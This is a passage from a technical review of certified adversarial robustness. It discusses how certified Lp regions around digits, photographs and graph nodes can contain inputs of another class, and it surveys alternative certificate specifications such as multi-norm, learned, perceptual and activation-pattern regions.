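| Adversarial examples and altered digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

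In the first two rows, adversarial training lowered agreement with people by 22 percentage points, which reproduces the earlier finding with new networks. Training on both kinds of image together recovered 13 of those points but lowered the score under the ordinary attack by 10. Rauter and colleagues calculate that training on both is the best option if between 43% and 90% of the attacks are invariance-based. The process was unstable, and earlier in training the same network had scored 87% under attack and 76% on the hand-made images, which suggests that a better procedure could reduce the trade-off further.

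When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network using labels assigned by the algorithm, its accuracy on unchanged digits fell to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. With human labels, its accuracy was 95.0%. A defender training this way therefore needs people to label the altered images, which limits the size of the training set. Rauter and colleagues had only 500 such images, all from one algorithm, and they did not certify any of their networks.

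In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues tried to avoid human labels altogether. They limited adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 photographs to 16/255, twice the usual size. At that limit, a change can make a frog look partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still uses the label "frog". When they raised the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 in one standard method, accuracy on unchanged photographs fell from 81.1% to 64.9%.

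Their own method alternates between two kinds of training image once the changes become large. The first kind is penalized for looking different from the original, as measured by an automatic test of visual similarity, and the network learns to give it the original's label. The second kind may have begun to look like another class, and for these images the network learns a blend of its answers for the original and for a more heavily changed version. With the same network design, this gave 80.2% accuracy on unchanged photographs and 29.6% under two attacks of 16/255 that tend to preserve the true label. The best earlier method scored 80.5% and 27.2%. The gain is modest, and Addepalli and colleagues did not measure agreement with people on photographs whose class had changed. Their method also uses the network's own prediction in place of a human label, so it may repeat the network's mistakes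 about what people see.

The trade-off also appears in text, where class changes are easier to produce automatically. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing a word with a synonym should usually leave the answer the same, while replacing it with an antonym should often change it. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with SAFER, which trains on random substitutions and certifies robustness to synonyms. They compared it with their own method, which moves the network's internal representation of a sentence closer to that of its synonym version and further from that of its antonym version. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with results for the better version of their method.

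| Model and training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack | Accuracy on unchanged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| BERT, SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
| BERT, balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 84.7% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% | 86.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 27.5% | 33.0% | 87.4% |

Balanced training resisted both attacks better than ordinary training, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms, especially for RoBERTa, where the synonym attack succeeded nearly as often as with ordinary training. The antonym figures assume that each swap changed the right answer. Chen and colleagues chose tasks where this is likely, but acknowledge that it sometimes fails, for instance when the replaced word has no bearing on the conclusion. SAFER's failures on antonyms show that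 training for a certificate can make a network less responsive to meaning. Because SAFER is designed to protect against synonym swaps, they don't show that a certified set of sentences contained one with a different right answer.

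## Whether certified regions for photographs and graphs contain other classes

The certified ball around a handwritten three can contain an eight because a few grey strokes are enough to change the digit. Whether photographs and graphs have the same problem depends on how far each input is from the nearest possible input of another class. Nobody can search every possible photograph to find this distance, so the evidence for photographs is indirect. Researchers can calculate it for some artificial graphs.

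### Aligned and misaligned distances

Tramèr and colleagues put the problem in general terms by imagining an oracle, a judge who gives every recognisable image its true label. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if it always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Take any image x, any image x₁ with the same true label and any image x₂ with a different one. An aligned distance must satisfy

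dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

As the shifted and altered threes showed, the L∞ norm fails this test on digits.

The size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different true label is ε*(x). If the certified radius is larger than ε*(x), the certified region contains an image of another class, and the classifier must mislabel it. A smaller radius under a misaligned distance can leave out images of x's own class, such as a shifted three when x is a three, and the classifier may mislabel those.

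Certification at the larger radius guarantees an error, while certification at the smaller radius only leaves one possible. A classifier that always agreed with the oracle could be certified at the smaller radius and still label the shifted three correctly, though the certificate would not guarantee that label. The argument therefore shows that small certificates are not enough, but not that they do harm. The evidence of harm at small radii comes from the experiments on adversarially trained digit networks.

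An aligned distance would remove the dilemma, but building one is as hard as classifying the images, because a program that had one could label any image by finding the nearest stored example. Tramèr and colleagues prove this and also show that a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels. This distance would not help a defender. A ball of radius 0.5 around one image of a three would contain every possible image of a three, so certifying it would mean proving that the classifier recognises them all.

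The lemma requires alignment at all distances, but a certificate requires only that no image of another class lies within its radius. A norm that is a poor measure of similarity between distant images may therefore still be safe at short range. Whether it is safe in practice depends on how ε*(x) compares with the radii that researchers certify.

### Features that are too robust

A network certified beyond ε*(x) gives wrong answers inside its certified balls, yet the certified digit network mislabelled only 2% to 3% of ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to how people assemble datasets. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Even an infinite collection made the same way might not contain a three with grey strokes that turn it into an eight, so misreading one would not raise a network's training or test error.

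They illustrate this with an artificial task whose true labels are +1 and −1. Each input has a feature that equals half the label, either 0.5 or −0.5, and the oracle reads the label from its sign. Another feature is always 1 or −1. In the world at large it has almost nothing to do with the label, and in their example its sign matches the label only 50.5% of the time. (The full task has many more weak features, which play no part in this argument.)

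People who build a dataset tend to leave out odd cases, which strengthens accidental correlations. In the cleaned dataset, the sign of the unreliable feature matches the label with probability (1 + 1/(1 + α))/2, where α is small. For α = 0.02, this is about 99%, so a classifier that uses only this feature is about 99% accurate on the cleaned data, apart from any labelling mistakes. No change smaller than 1 can reverse the sign of a feature that equals 1 or −1, so at an L∞ radius of 0.99, every input has a valid certificate and the certified accuracy is still about 99%.

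If an input's features are 0.5 and 1, subtracting 0.6 from the first gives −0.1. This changes the true label, but the classifier still uses the second feature, so its answer stays the same. An attacker can do this to every input that the classifier labelled correctly. A classifier that uses the same feature as the oracle would avoid this error, but a change of just over 0.5 can flip its answer. A benchmark that measured certified accuracy at a radius of 0.6 would therefore give the first classifier about 99% and the second 0%.

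MNIST probably contains features of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than one half as an example. Across all the ways to draw digits, this number should be a poor predictor of eights, but in MNIST it predicts them fairly well, and L∞ noise of 0.4 does not make it useless. In an earlier paper, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that researchers should track invariance as well as accuracy and sensitivity, but certificates do not measure invariance. For example, a Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's scores can change, but it does not require them to change when the true class does.

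The artificial task also suggests that a defender who knows a feature should not matter can randomise it in the training data, which forces the network to use something else. Tramèr and colleagues added rotations and shifts to adversarial training on digits for this reason. The networks then agreed with human labels more often, but those trained with large noise limits still agreed less often than an undefended network. Larger noise limits also made it harder to train a network that resisted both the noise and the movements. The researchers had expected this, because at large limits the training rewards the network for keeping labels that people consider wrong. For limits of 0.25 and above, training worked only if they started at 0.2 and raised the limit in steps of 0.05.

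### Distances between classes in standard datasets

A network can fit its training images at radius ε only if images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, since the radius-ε balls around them cannot overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in the L∞ norm for four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. They were testing the common claim that robust classifiers must be less accurate because classes lie close together.

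| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual ε. To get the SVHN figure, Yang and colleagues removed three of 73,257 images. Those three were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases.

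Yang and colleagues then prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and keeps the correct label under every change of up to r. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. On CIFAR-10, an attacked photograph is at most 0.031 from a member of its own class. Since the original was at least 0.212 from every other class, the attacked version is still at least 0.181 from them. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict, and that the tradeoff seen in practice comes from training methods.

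The main objection to extending the digit result to photographs is that the certified ball should contain only one class if the nearest image of another class is several times further away than ε.

Images of another class can exist much closer to a digit than any in the dataset, so the distances the objection relies on do not show that a radius is safe. People gave a new label to 88% of the MNIST test digits edited by hand within a radius of 0.4, although no test digit is closer than 0.812 to a training digit of another class. The classifier in the proof would assign each edited digit to the class of its original, which is still its nearest neighbour, so its label would differ from people's whenever they saw a new digit. Wide gaps between the classes in a dataset may contribute to the problem, because they allow an overly robust network to fit its training images.

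Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets and could not measure the full range of images the datasets were drawn from. They accept that some photographs of dogs may look like cats, but argue that such images are too rare to appear in the test sets. This is a good defence of their claim about accuracy on test sets, but it does not rule out attacks, because an attacker can make the rare images on purpose. Their definition of robustness also requires the original label throughout the ball, so a classifier that keeps that label counts as robust even if the true class changes inside the ball.

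Later theory does not resolve this problem. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. An image is safe from changes of size ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and in many dimensions this inner region is very small. Shrinking the radius of a ball by 1% in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. Concentration alone is not enough, since two classes could occupy the same small region, but Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier can exist when classes are concentrated in well-separated regions. They too count the original label as correct everywhere within ε of an image, but an edited digit can lie outside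 the small region that natural digits occupy and still be easy for people to read.

Training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of artificial tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple learning method also reaches 100% ordinary accuracy on every task. Yet the paper proves that any learning method produces classifiers with an average robust accuracy below 51%. Ordinary accuracy is easy to learn because one feature reveals the label, but robustness requires a rule that combines other features and differs from task to task.

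### Class changes in photographs

Direct evidence on photographs consists mostly of examples. Tramèr and colleagues turned an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple with an L2 change of 19, and replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry with a change of 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. In the L∞ norm, they cite Co and colleagues' finding that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and shower curtains are another ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues reliably fooled human raters with changes of 25/255, and Tsipras and colleagues used changes of 32/255 to blend one class into another.

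These sizes are upper limits on ε*(x) for particular photographs, because nobody showed that a smaller change would fail. The CIFAR-10 examples weaken the argument from class separation. Yang and colleagues measured a separation of 0.212, so their proof applies to radii up to half of that, 0.106 or 27/255, and people no longer see the original class at some of these radii.

The table gives recent certified accuracies in the L2 norm. The Lipschitz figures are the best results in *LipNeXt*, which scaled this kind of network to two billion weights. Hedayatnia and colleagues obtained the smoothing figures with a denoiser on 100 photographs.

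| Images | Type of proof | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz bound | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz bound | 0.28 | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz bound | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz bound | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz bound | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 0.5 | 74% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 3.0 | 29% |

The CIFAR-10 network, trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model, labelled 92.7% of unchanged photographs correctly. On ImageNet, the researchers trained a separate network for each radius, and these labelled 57.0% and 41.0% of unchanged photographs correctly. Progress has been gradual. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the earlier Lipschitz network in the same comparison certified 14.2% of photographs.

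The change that produced the pineapple is 19 times the largest Lipschitz radius in the table and more than six times the largest smoothing radius. Common smoothing settings cannot certify a radius that large. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which adapts the noise to each image, uses noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0 on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies. With that many copies, ordinary smoothing at σ = 1.0 can certify a radius of at most about 3.2.

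An attacker can concentrate the whole L2 budget on one spot, so repainting a smaller object takes a smaller budget. Suppose repainting an object means changing each of its colour values by 0.3. A budget of 19 then covers 19²/0.3², or about 4,000 values, which at three values per pixel is a square about 37 pixels wide. A budget of 3 covers a square about 6 pixels wide, and a budget of 1 a square about 2 pixels wide. Few photographs get their label from an object that small. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to appear in every dataset with small objects, and say it is not yet visible on ImageNet because ImageNet networks withstand only very small changes.

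### The standard radius on CIFAR-10

The L∞ radius of 8/255 is a harder case. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used AutoAttack at this radius against a CIFAR-10 network that had adversarial training but no certificate. The network correctly labelled 93.7% of unchanged photographs and 73.7% of attacked ones. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described this result as the best.

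The attack fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same new label as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of another class. The remaining 61% showed no clear object.

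The benchmark counted the network's answers as errors on about 280 images, or 2.8% of the test set, where people agreed with the network. A certificate that guaranteed the original label at 8/255 for one of these photographs would cover an image that most of the raters assigned to another class. If the raters are typical, a classifier that agreed with people could have a certified accuracy of at most about 97% at this radius.

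The true limit could be lower. AutoAttack searched for images that fooled the network, not for images that changed what people see, and nobody checked the 7,371 attacked photographs that the network labelled correctly. On digits, people editing by hand found far more class changes than an automated search did. However, the panel had only three raters, all from one research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same photographs before the attack, so some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise from the start.

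Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated a ceiling on robustness in two ways. First, they estimated that people would average 90.5% accuracy on the whole attacked set, assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 photographs correctly. Second, they trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and extrapolated the trend, which levelled off near 90% even with unlimited data and computation. After they removed the invalid images, the network's accuracy rose to 79.5% and the estimate for people rose to 96.5%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the network's shortfall, but a gap of 17 percentage points remains.

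Judging by these distances, the problem is severe for digits at an L∞ radius of 0.4 and substantial at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it begins at 8/255, where it affects at least a few per cent of photographs, and it should be common by 25/255. It does not yet limit certified accuracy at 8/255, since the large CROWN-IBP networks in the spoofing experiments reached only about 29%. It should be rare for L2 certificates on ImageNet up to a radius of about 3.

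It is less clear whether L2 certified regions on CIFAR-10 contain other classes, because the known class changes there are in the L∞ norm. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph has an L2 size of 1.74. The Lipschitz radii of up to 0.42 are well below this, so for most photographs those regions probably contain no other class. Smoothing is sometimes tested at a radius of 1.0, which is large enough to change a third of the values by 8/255. Nobody has measured how often such a change alters the class.

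### Graphs whose true classes can be calculated

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node, for example by topic, using the node's features and those of its neighbours. An attacker can add or remove edges, and the usual threat model limits the number of changes. People can tell what an altered photograph shows by looking at it, but they cannot easily tell a node's class by looking at a large graph.

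Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided this difficulty by generating graphs from known probabilities. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, and each node is equally likely to belong to either of two classes. The chance that two nodes share an edge is 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are not. The features of each class follow a bell curve, and a number K sets the distance between the two curves. Because the researchers knew all these probabilities, they could calculate which class was more likely for any node, before and after an attack, and they treated that class as the true one.

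Adding a few edges can change which class a node more likely belongs to. An edge to a node of class A is 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, times as likely if the target also belongs to A. Suppose the target has three neighbours in A and one in B. Its edges alone favour A by 4.2², or about 18 to 1. If an attacker adds edges to three more nodes in B, the target has four neighbours in B, and its edges favour B by 4.2 to 1.

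Gosch and colleagues added edges from nodes to nodes of the other class and counted how often the true class changed. In their graphs, K sets how far apart the two classes' features are. At K = 1, features alone give the correct class 68.4% of the time, and features and edges together give it 91.7% of the time. At K = 3, the figures are 92.6% and 97.4%.

| Edges the attacker may change | True class changed, K = 1 | True class changed, K = 3 |
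|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% |
| The node's degree | 55.4% | 21.9% |
| The node's degree plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% |

These budgets are at the low end of what researchers use. Some studies instead limit the total number of changes in the whole graph. In Cora, a citation network with 5,278 edges, a limit of 5% allows 263 changes, and the attacker could make all of them at one node.

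Gosch and colleagues tested networks under attack and did not certify them, but their results imply that certified regions can contain other classes. At K = 1, a proof that a node's predicted label stays the same under any change to at most d + 2 edges, where d is the node's degree, would for nearly every node cover graphs in which its true class has changed. Such a proof is easy to obtain for a classifier that uses only a node's features, because changing edges cannot affect its predictions.

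The graph networks also kept the same label after the true class had changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness and measured how much of each network's robustness it accounted for. For a standard graph network at K = 0.5, with an attack budget equal to the node's degree, the share was 30.3% under a weak attack and 11.4% under a strong one. Every graph network they tested was over-robust wherever the edges mattered for the class. Under a strong attack, however, correcting for changes of class did not alter the networks' ranking by robustness.

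Label propagation spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges. Adding it to the same network lowered over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9%, with no loss of accuracy on unchanged graphs. It helps because the prediction then depends more directly on the classes of the node's neighbours.

Evidence from real graphs is weaker because nobody can calculate their true classes. In Cora-ML, another citation network, a graph neural network typically gave a paper with one edge the same label even after the attacker added more than ten edges to papers on one other topic. On the artificial graphs, that many changes would usually have reversed the true class.

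Gosch and colleagues also prove that robustness and accuracy need not conflict when a classifier labels a newly added node, provided that robustness is required only for changes that preserve the true class. The classifier that always picks the more likely class is then both the most accurate and the most robust. Applying this definition requires a reference that gives the true class of every altered input. For artificial graphs, the recipe used to generate them provides that reference, but for photographs the only reference so far is human judgement.

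## Attempts to certify the changes that matter

Nobody can write down the full set of photographs that people would put in the same class as a given one. Researchers have looked instead for sets that come closer to it than an Lp ball does and still allow a proof. If S(x) is the chosen set of altered versions of an image x, the certified statement becomes

for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x).

In an ordinary certificate, S(x) is a ball. Any other choice of S(x) needs its own proof method, and its users have to trust that S(x) contains the changes they care about and no images of another class.

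### Several norms or transformations at once

The most direct way to enlarge S(x) is to join several balls. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) uses an L∞, an L2 and an L1 ball around each image. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values. The radii are chosen so that no ball contains another, and an image counts as certified only if the classifier gives the correct label throughout all three balls.

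A certificate in one norm may give little protection in another. By a theorem of Cullen and colleagues, an L2 certificate of radius 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph covers L∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) found that none of their L1 attacks lay in the L∞ ball and none of their L∞ attacks lay in the L1 ball.

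Jiang and colleagues trained on the worst interval bounds over the L∞ and L2 balls. They added a penalty that makes the two sets of bounds similar on images the network can already certify. The table gives certified accuracy at L∞, L2 and L1 radii of 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0 for MNIST, and 8/255, 0.5 and 1.0 for CIFAR-10.

| Images and training | Unchanged images | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
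| MNIST, L∞ only | 98.7% | 92.1% | 69.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| MNIST, L2 only | 99.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, combined | 98.0% | 89.4% | 85.9% | 71.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ first, then combined | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

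On digits, the combined guarantee lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with L∞ training. On CIFAR-10, the network with the best combined guarantee labelled only 40.2% of unchanged photographs correctly, about half the figure for L2 training alone.

Croce and Hein found a way to certify robustness in every Lp norm with p ≥ 1 by controlling only the L1 and L∞ norms. In two dimensions, an L∞ ball is a square and an L1 ball is a diamond. The largest disc covered by a square of half-width 0.6 and a diamond of radius 1 has radius 0.72. A linear classifier has a straight boundary, and a straight line that misses both shapes also misses every segment joining them. Adding those segments to the covered area allows a disc of radius 0.83. ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, so the training method pushes both the class boundary and the edges of the surrounding linear piece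 away from each training image, according to the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020). A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* (2021), uses the same geometry as a rule of thumb for networks without certified robustness.

Separate certificates do not cover an attacker who makes two kinds of change together. Suppose a classifier takes a picture and its caption as input, and the correct class leads by 1.0. If the worst permitted change to either one reduces the lead by 0.6, the classifier passes both separate checks, but the two changes together reduce the lead to −0.2. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) adds noise to both parts of such an input and solves a single worst-case problem. Its certificate covers any L2 change of limited size combined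 with a limited number of discrete changes, such as swapped words.

Li and colleagues certify combined image transformations in a similar way, by smoothing over all the settings at once. S(x) then contains every image that the transformations can produce with settings in a stated range. On ImageNet, they certified 70.0% of photographs against brightness changes of up to 40% of the pixel range, and 61.4% when contrast could also vary by 40%. They certified 32.8% against a mixture of blur, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports a similar fall, from 62% for contrast and brightness together to 20% for a mixture of four transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) extended certificates to defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation, but certified accuracy was lower than for simpler changes.

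All these guarantees assume that the attacker uses only the listed changes, within the listed ranges.

### Changes learned from pairs of images

Some changes have no convenient formula, but a defender can photograph them. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generative model on pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other. An encoder compresses the difference between the two into a short list of numbers, z. A decoder, g, then rebuilds the altered image from the original x and z. The learned set is

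S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

This is a ball in the space of z, which the decoder turns into a set of images. To prove a certificate, Wong and Kolter add noise to z instead of to the pixels. Let F(z, x) be the label that wins the vote over the images g(z + noise, x). With x fixed, F is an ordinary smoothed classifier whose input is z, so the usual formula gives a radius ε for which

for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, F(z, x) = F(0, x).

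As with certificates for rotation, the proof covers a vote that starts from the original photograph but not one that starts from the altered version. A system in use may never receive the original.

Wong and Kolter trained one such model on 12 kinds of corruption from CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Their best certified accuracy at a radius of 3.9 was 39.4%, from a classifier that labelled 86.7% of clean photographs correctly. Half of the real corruptions lie within that radius, but they are mostly milder kinds, such as defocus blur and JPEG compression. Fog, frost and snow generally lie beyond a radius of 5, so the certificate leaves most of them out. Wong and Kolter could not certify any photographs at a radius of 10.2, which would include three quarters of the corruptions.

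### A worked example with lighting

Wong and Kolter also learned a set for changes in lighting, from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every part of a picture by its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper. Their smoothed network was 30.7% accurate under varied lighting. Its certified accuracy was 12.4% at a radius of 7.35, which covers half of the lighting changes in the data.

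A simpler model shows what such a certificate leaves out. Suppose z is a single number, learned from pairs of pictures in which a lamp moved from one side of a room to the other. The decoder multiplies the brightness of the picture's left half by 1 + 0.1z and its right half by 1 − 0.1z. A certificate for every z between −3 and 3 covers all lamp positions from one that makes the left half 30% brighter to one that makes the right half 30% brighter.

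If sunlight through a blind leaves every other stripe of a wall 30% darker, the wall's pixels, which were all 0.5, now alternate between 0.5 and 0.35. No value of z can produce this picture, because the decoder always changes the whole left half by the same factor. The picture is therefore outside S(x), even though no pixel has changed by more than the lamp could change it. The certificate is valid whether or not the classifier labels the striped wall correctly.

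Wong and Kolter's real model uses 256 numbers and can blend the lighting conditions it learned, so it covers much more than this one. But the proof covers only the images the decoder can produce, and users have no list of them. Coverage is approximate even for familiar lighting, where the closest image in the learned set differed from the real photograph by 0.006 on average. If this is the mean squared error per pixel value, as the paper's definition suggests, a typical value is off by about 0.08.

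The set can also be too large. At the full radius of 17, dark shadows began to cover parts of the scene in the most harmful images. Someone has to decide whether people could still recognise the materials in the shadowed areas.

### Proofs over a generative model's outputs

Researchers usually check robustness at a finite list of test images. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed checking it over the images that a generative model can produce, so that the claim would apply to a very large and representative set.

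*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) checks each feature separately. An encoder turns an image into a latent code, a list of numbers from which the generator can redraw it. The method certifies that whenever the entries for one feature change by at most ε, the classifier's scores satisfy a chosen inequality, for example that the correct class outscores a particular rival. It proves this by interval bound propagation, starting from the code instead of the pixels. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) certifies the classifier along the straight line between two codes. If the classifier is wrong in some places, the method can still compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that it is right at a random point on the line.

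These proofs are useful only if nearby codes give images with similar meanings. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) tested this on BigGAN, an image generator, and found that images with nearby codes could differ sharply in meaning. A small ball of codes could then include the code for an image of another class, and the certificate would guarantee the wrong label for that image. The paper therefore requires that each kind of change follow a single direction among the codes and that the image change continuously along it.

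### Certified perceptual distances

A different approach keeps the ball but replaces the norm with a distance d that agrees better with human judgement:

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Modern perceptual distances use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the embeddings. An attacker can fool these networks too. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested a leading distance called DreamSim on NIGHT, a dataset in which people had judged which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time. When an attack changed the reference picture by an L2 distance of 0.5, agreement fell to 46.3%, and at a distance of 2.0 it fell to 0.9%.

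LipSim is a replacement whose distance provably cannot change sharply when an image changes slightly. Its network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and its embeddings e(x) all have length 1. The distance between two images is 1 − e(x₁)·e(x₂), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Adding a change δ to the first image moves its embedding by at most ‖δ‖₂. Since the other embedding has length 1, the distance also changes by at most ‖δ‖₂.

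The same argument certifies a choice between two pictures, x₀ and x₁. If x₁ is closer to the reference picture by a margin M, that choice cannot change until the reference picture has moved by at least

R = M / ‖e(x₀) − e(x₁)‖₂.

With a margin of 0.1 and embeddings 0.5 apart, R is 0.2. In the version of LipSim that emphasized robustness most, the distance matched people's judgments 82.9% of the time. Its choices were both right and certified 66.4% of the time at an L2 radius of 0.14 and 23.5% of the time at 0.42. A less robust version certified only 11.2% at 0.42, yet it was still right 82.9% of the time under an attack of size 0.5. The proof is therefore probably much more cautious than necessary.

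LipSim certifies its distance between images inside an L2 ball. It does not prove that a classifier keeps its label for every image that looks similar. Such a proof would be easy for a classifier that uses only LipSim's embeddings, because the distance measures how far apart two embeddings are. But it would show only that images close together under LipSim's distance get the same label, and users would still have to trust that people see those images as similar. LipSim's results did not match people's answers in about one comparison in six, and a distance that fully matched human judgment would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

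### Radii and shapes that depend on the input

Randomized smoothing gives each image its own radius, which depends on how decisively the classifier's votes on noisy copies of the image favor one class. A better specification would certify each image x out to a radius r(x) smaller than ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that alters the true label. But nobody can calculate ε*(x) for a photograph, and the distances between classes in a dataset can greatly overstate it.

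Defenders can also change the shape of the region. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) adds different amounts of noise to different pixel values. Dividing each value by its own noise level σᵢ turns the problem back into ordinary smoothing, so for bell-curve noise the label stays the same for every change δ with

√(Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that allows larger changes where there is more noise. If the right-hand side is 2, a value with σᵢ = 0.1 can change by up to 0.2 if nothing else changes, and one with σᵢ = 1 by up to 2. The method improved on ordinary smoothing for every norm and noise distribution in its tests. These tests included a variant that picks the noise separately for each input. The formula assumes the same noise levels at every point in the region, so a system that picks them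 for each image must ensure that an attacker's change does not alter them. The method also chooses noise levels to obtain larger certificates, which does not guarantee that the region is longer in the directions people ignore.

Pal and colleagues let the training images determine the shape of the certified region. They assume that each class lies close to a flat, low-dimensional subspace. For example, suppose two classes lie along two different lines on a floor, and a classifier chooses the nearest line. Lifting a point straight up does not change which line is nearest, so a certificate can allow a lift of any height. Their certified regions are polyhedra (solids with flat faces) whose faces depend on selected training images. On MNIST, the method certified some changes that randomized smoothing could not, and the two worked best in combination. Its user has to trust that the data lie near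 such subspaces and that the "upward" changes never turn an image into one of another class.

### Patterns inside the network

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) specify the region to certify without using a reference image. They found that two MNIST digits of the same class are usually much further apart than 0.05, the largest L∞ radius used in a 2021 verification competition. Certified balls around the training digits therefore covered none of the test digits.

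Their specification uses the network's ReLUs, each of which is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. For each class, they list the ReLUs that are on for at least 99% of its training images and those that are off for at least 99%. An input follows the pattern if every ReLU on the list is in the expected state. The certified statement is

for every x that follows the pattern of class c, f(x) = c.

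The proof uses Marabou, a solver that searches for counterexamples. Fixing a ReLU as active or inactive makes the search easier, because the solver can then treat it as a linear function.

Marabou proved that if an input follows the pattern for ones, the network labels it a one. Of the 1,135 ones in the test set, 959 (84%) follow this pattern, and no other test digit does. Across all ten classes, 7,815 of the 10,000 test digits follow the pattern of their own class, and 24 follow the pattern of another class. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow two patterns. When they relaxed the lists to include only ReLUs that were in the same state for every training image, more digits followed the patterns, but for any two patterns they could construct an input that followed both.

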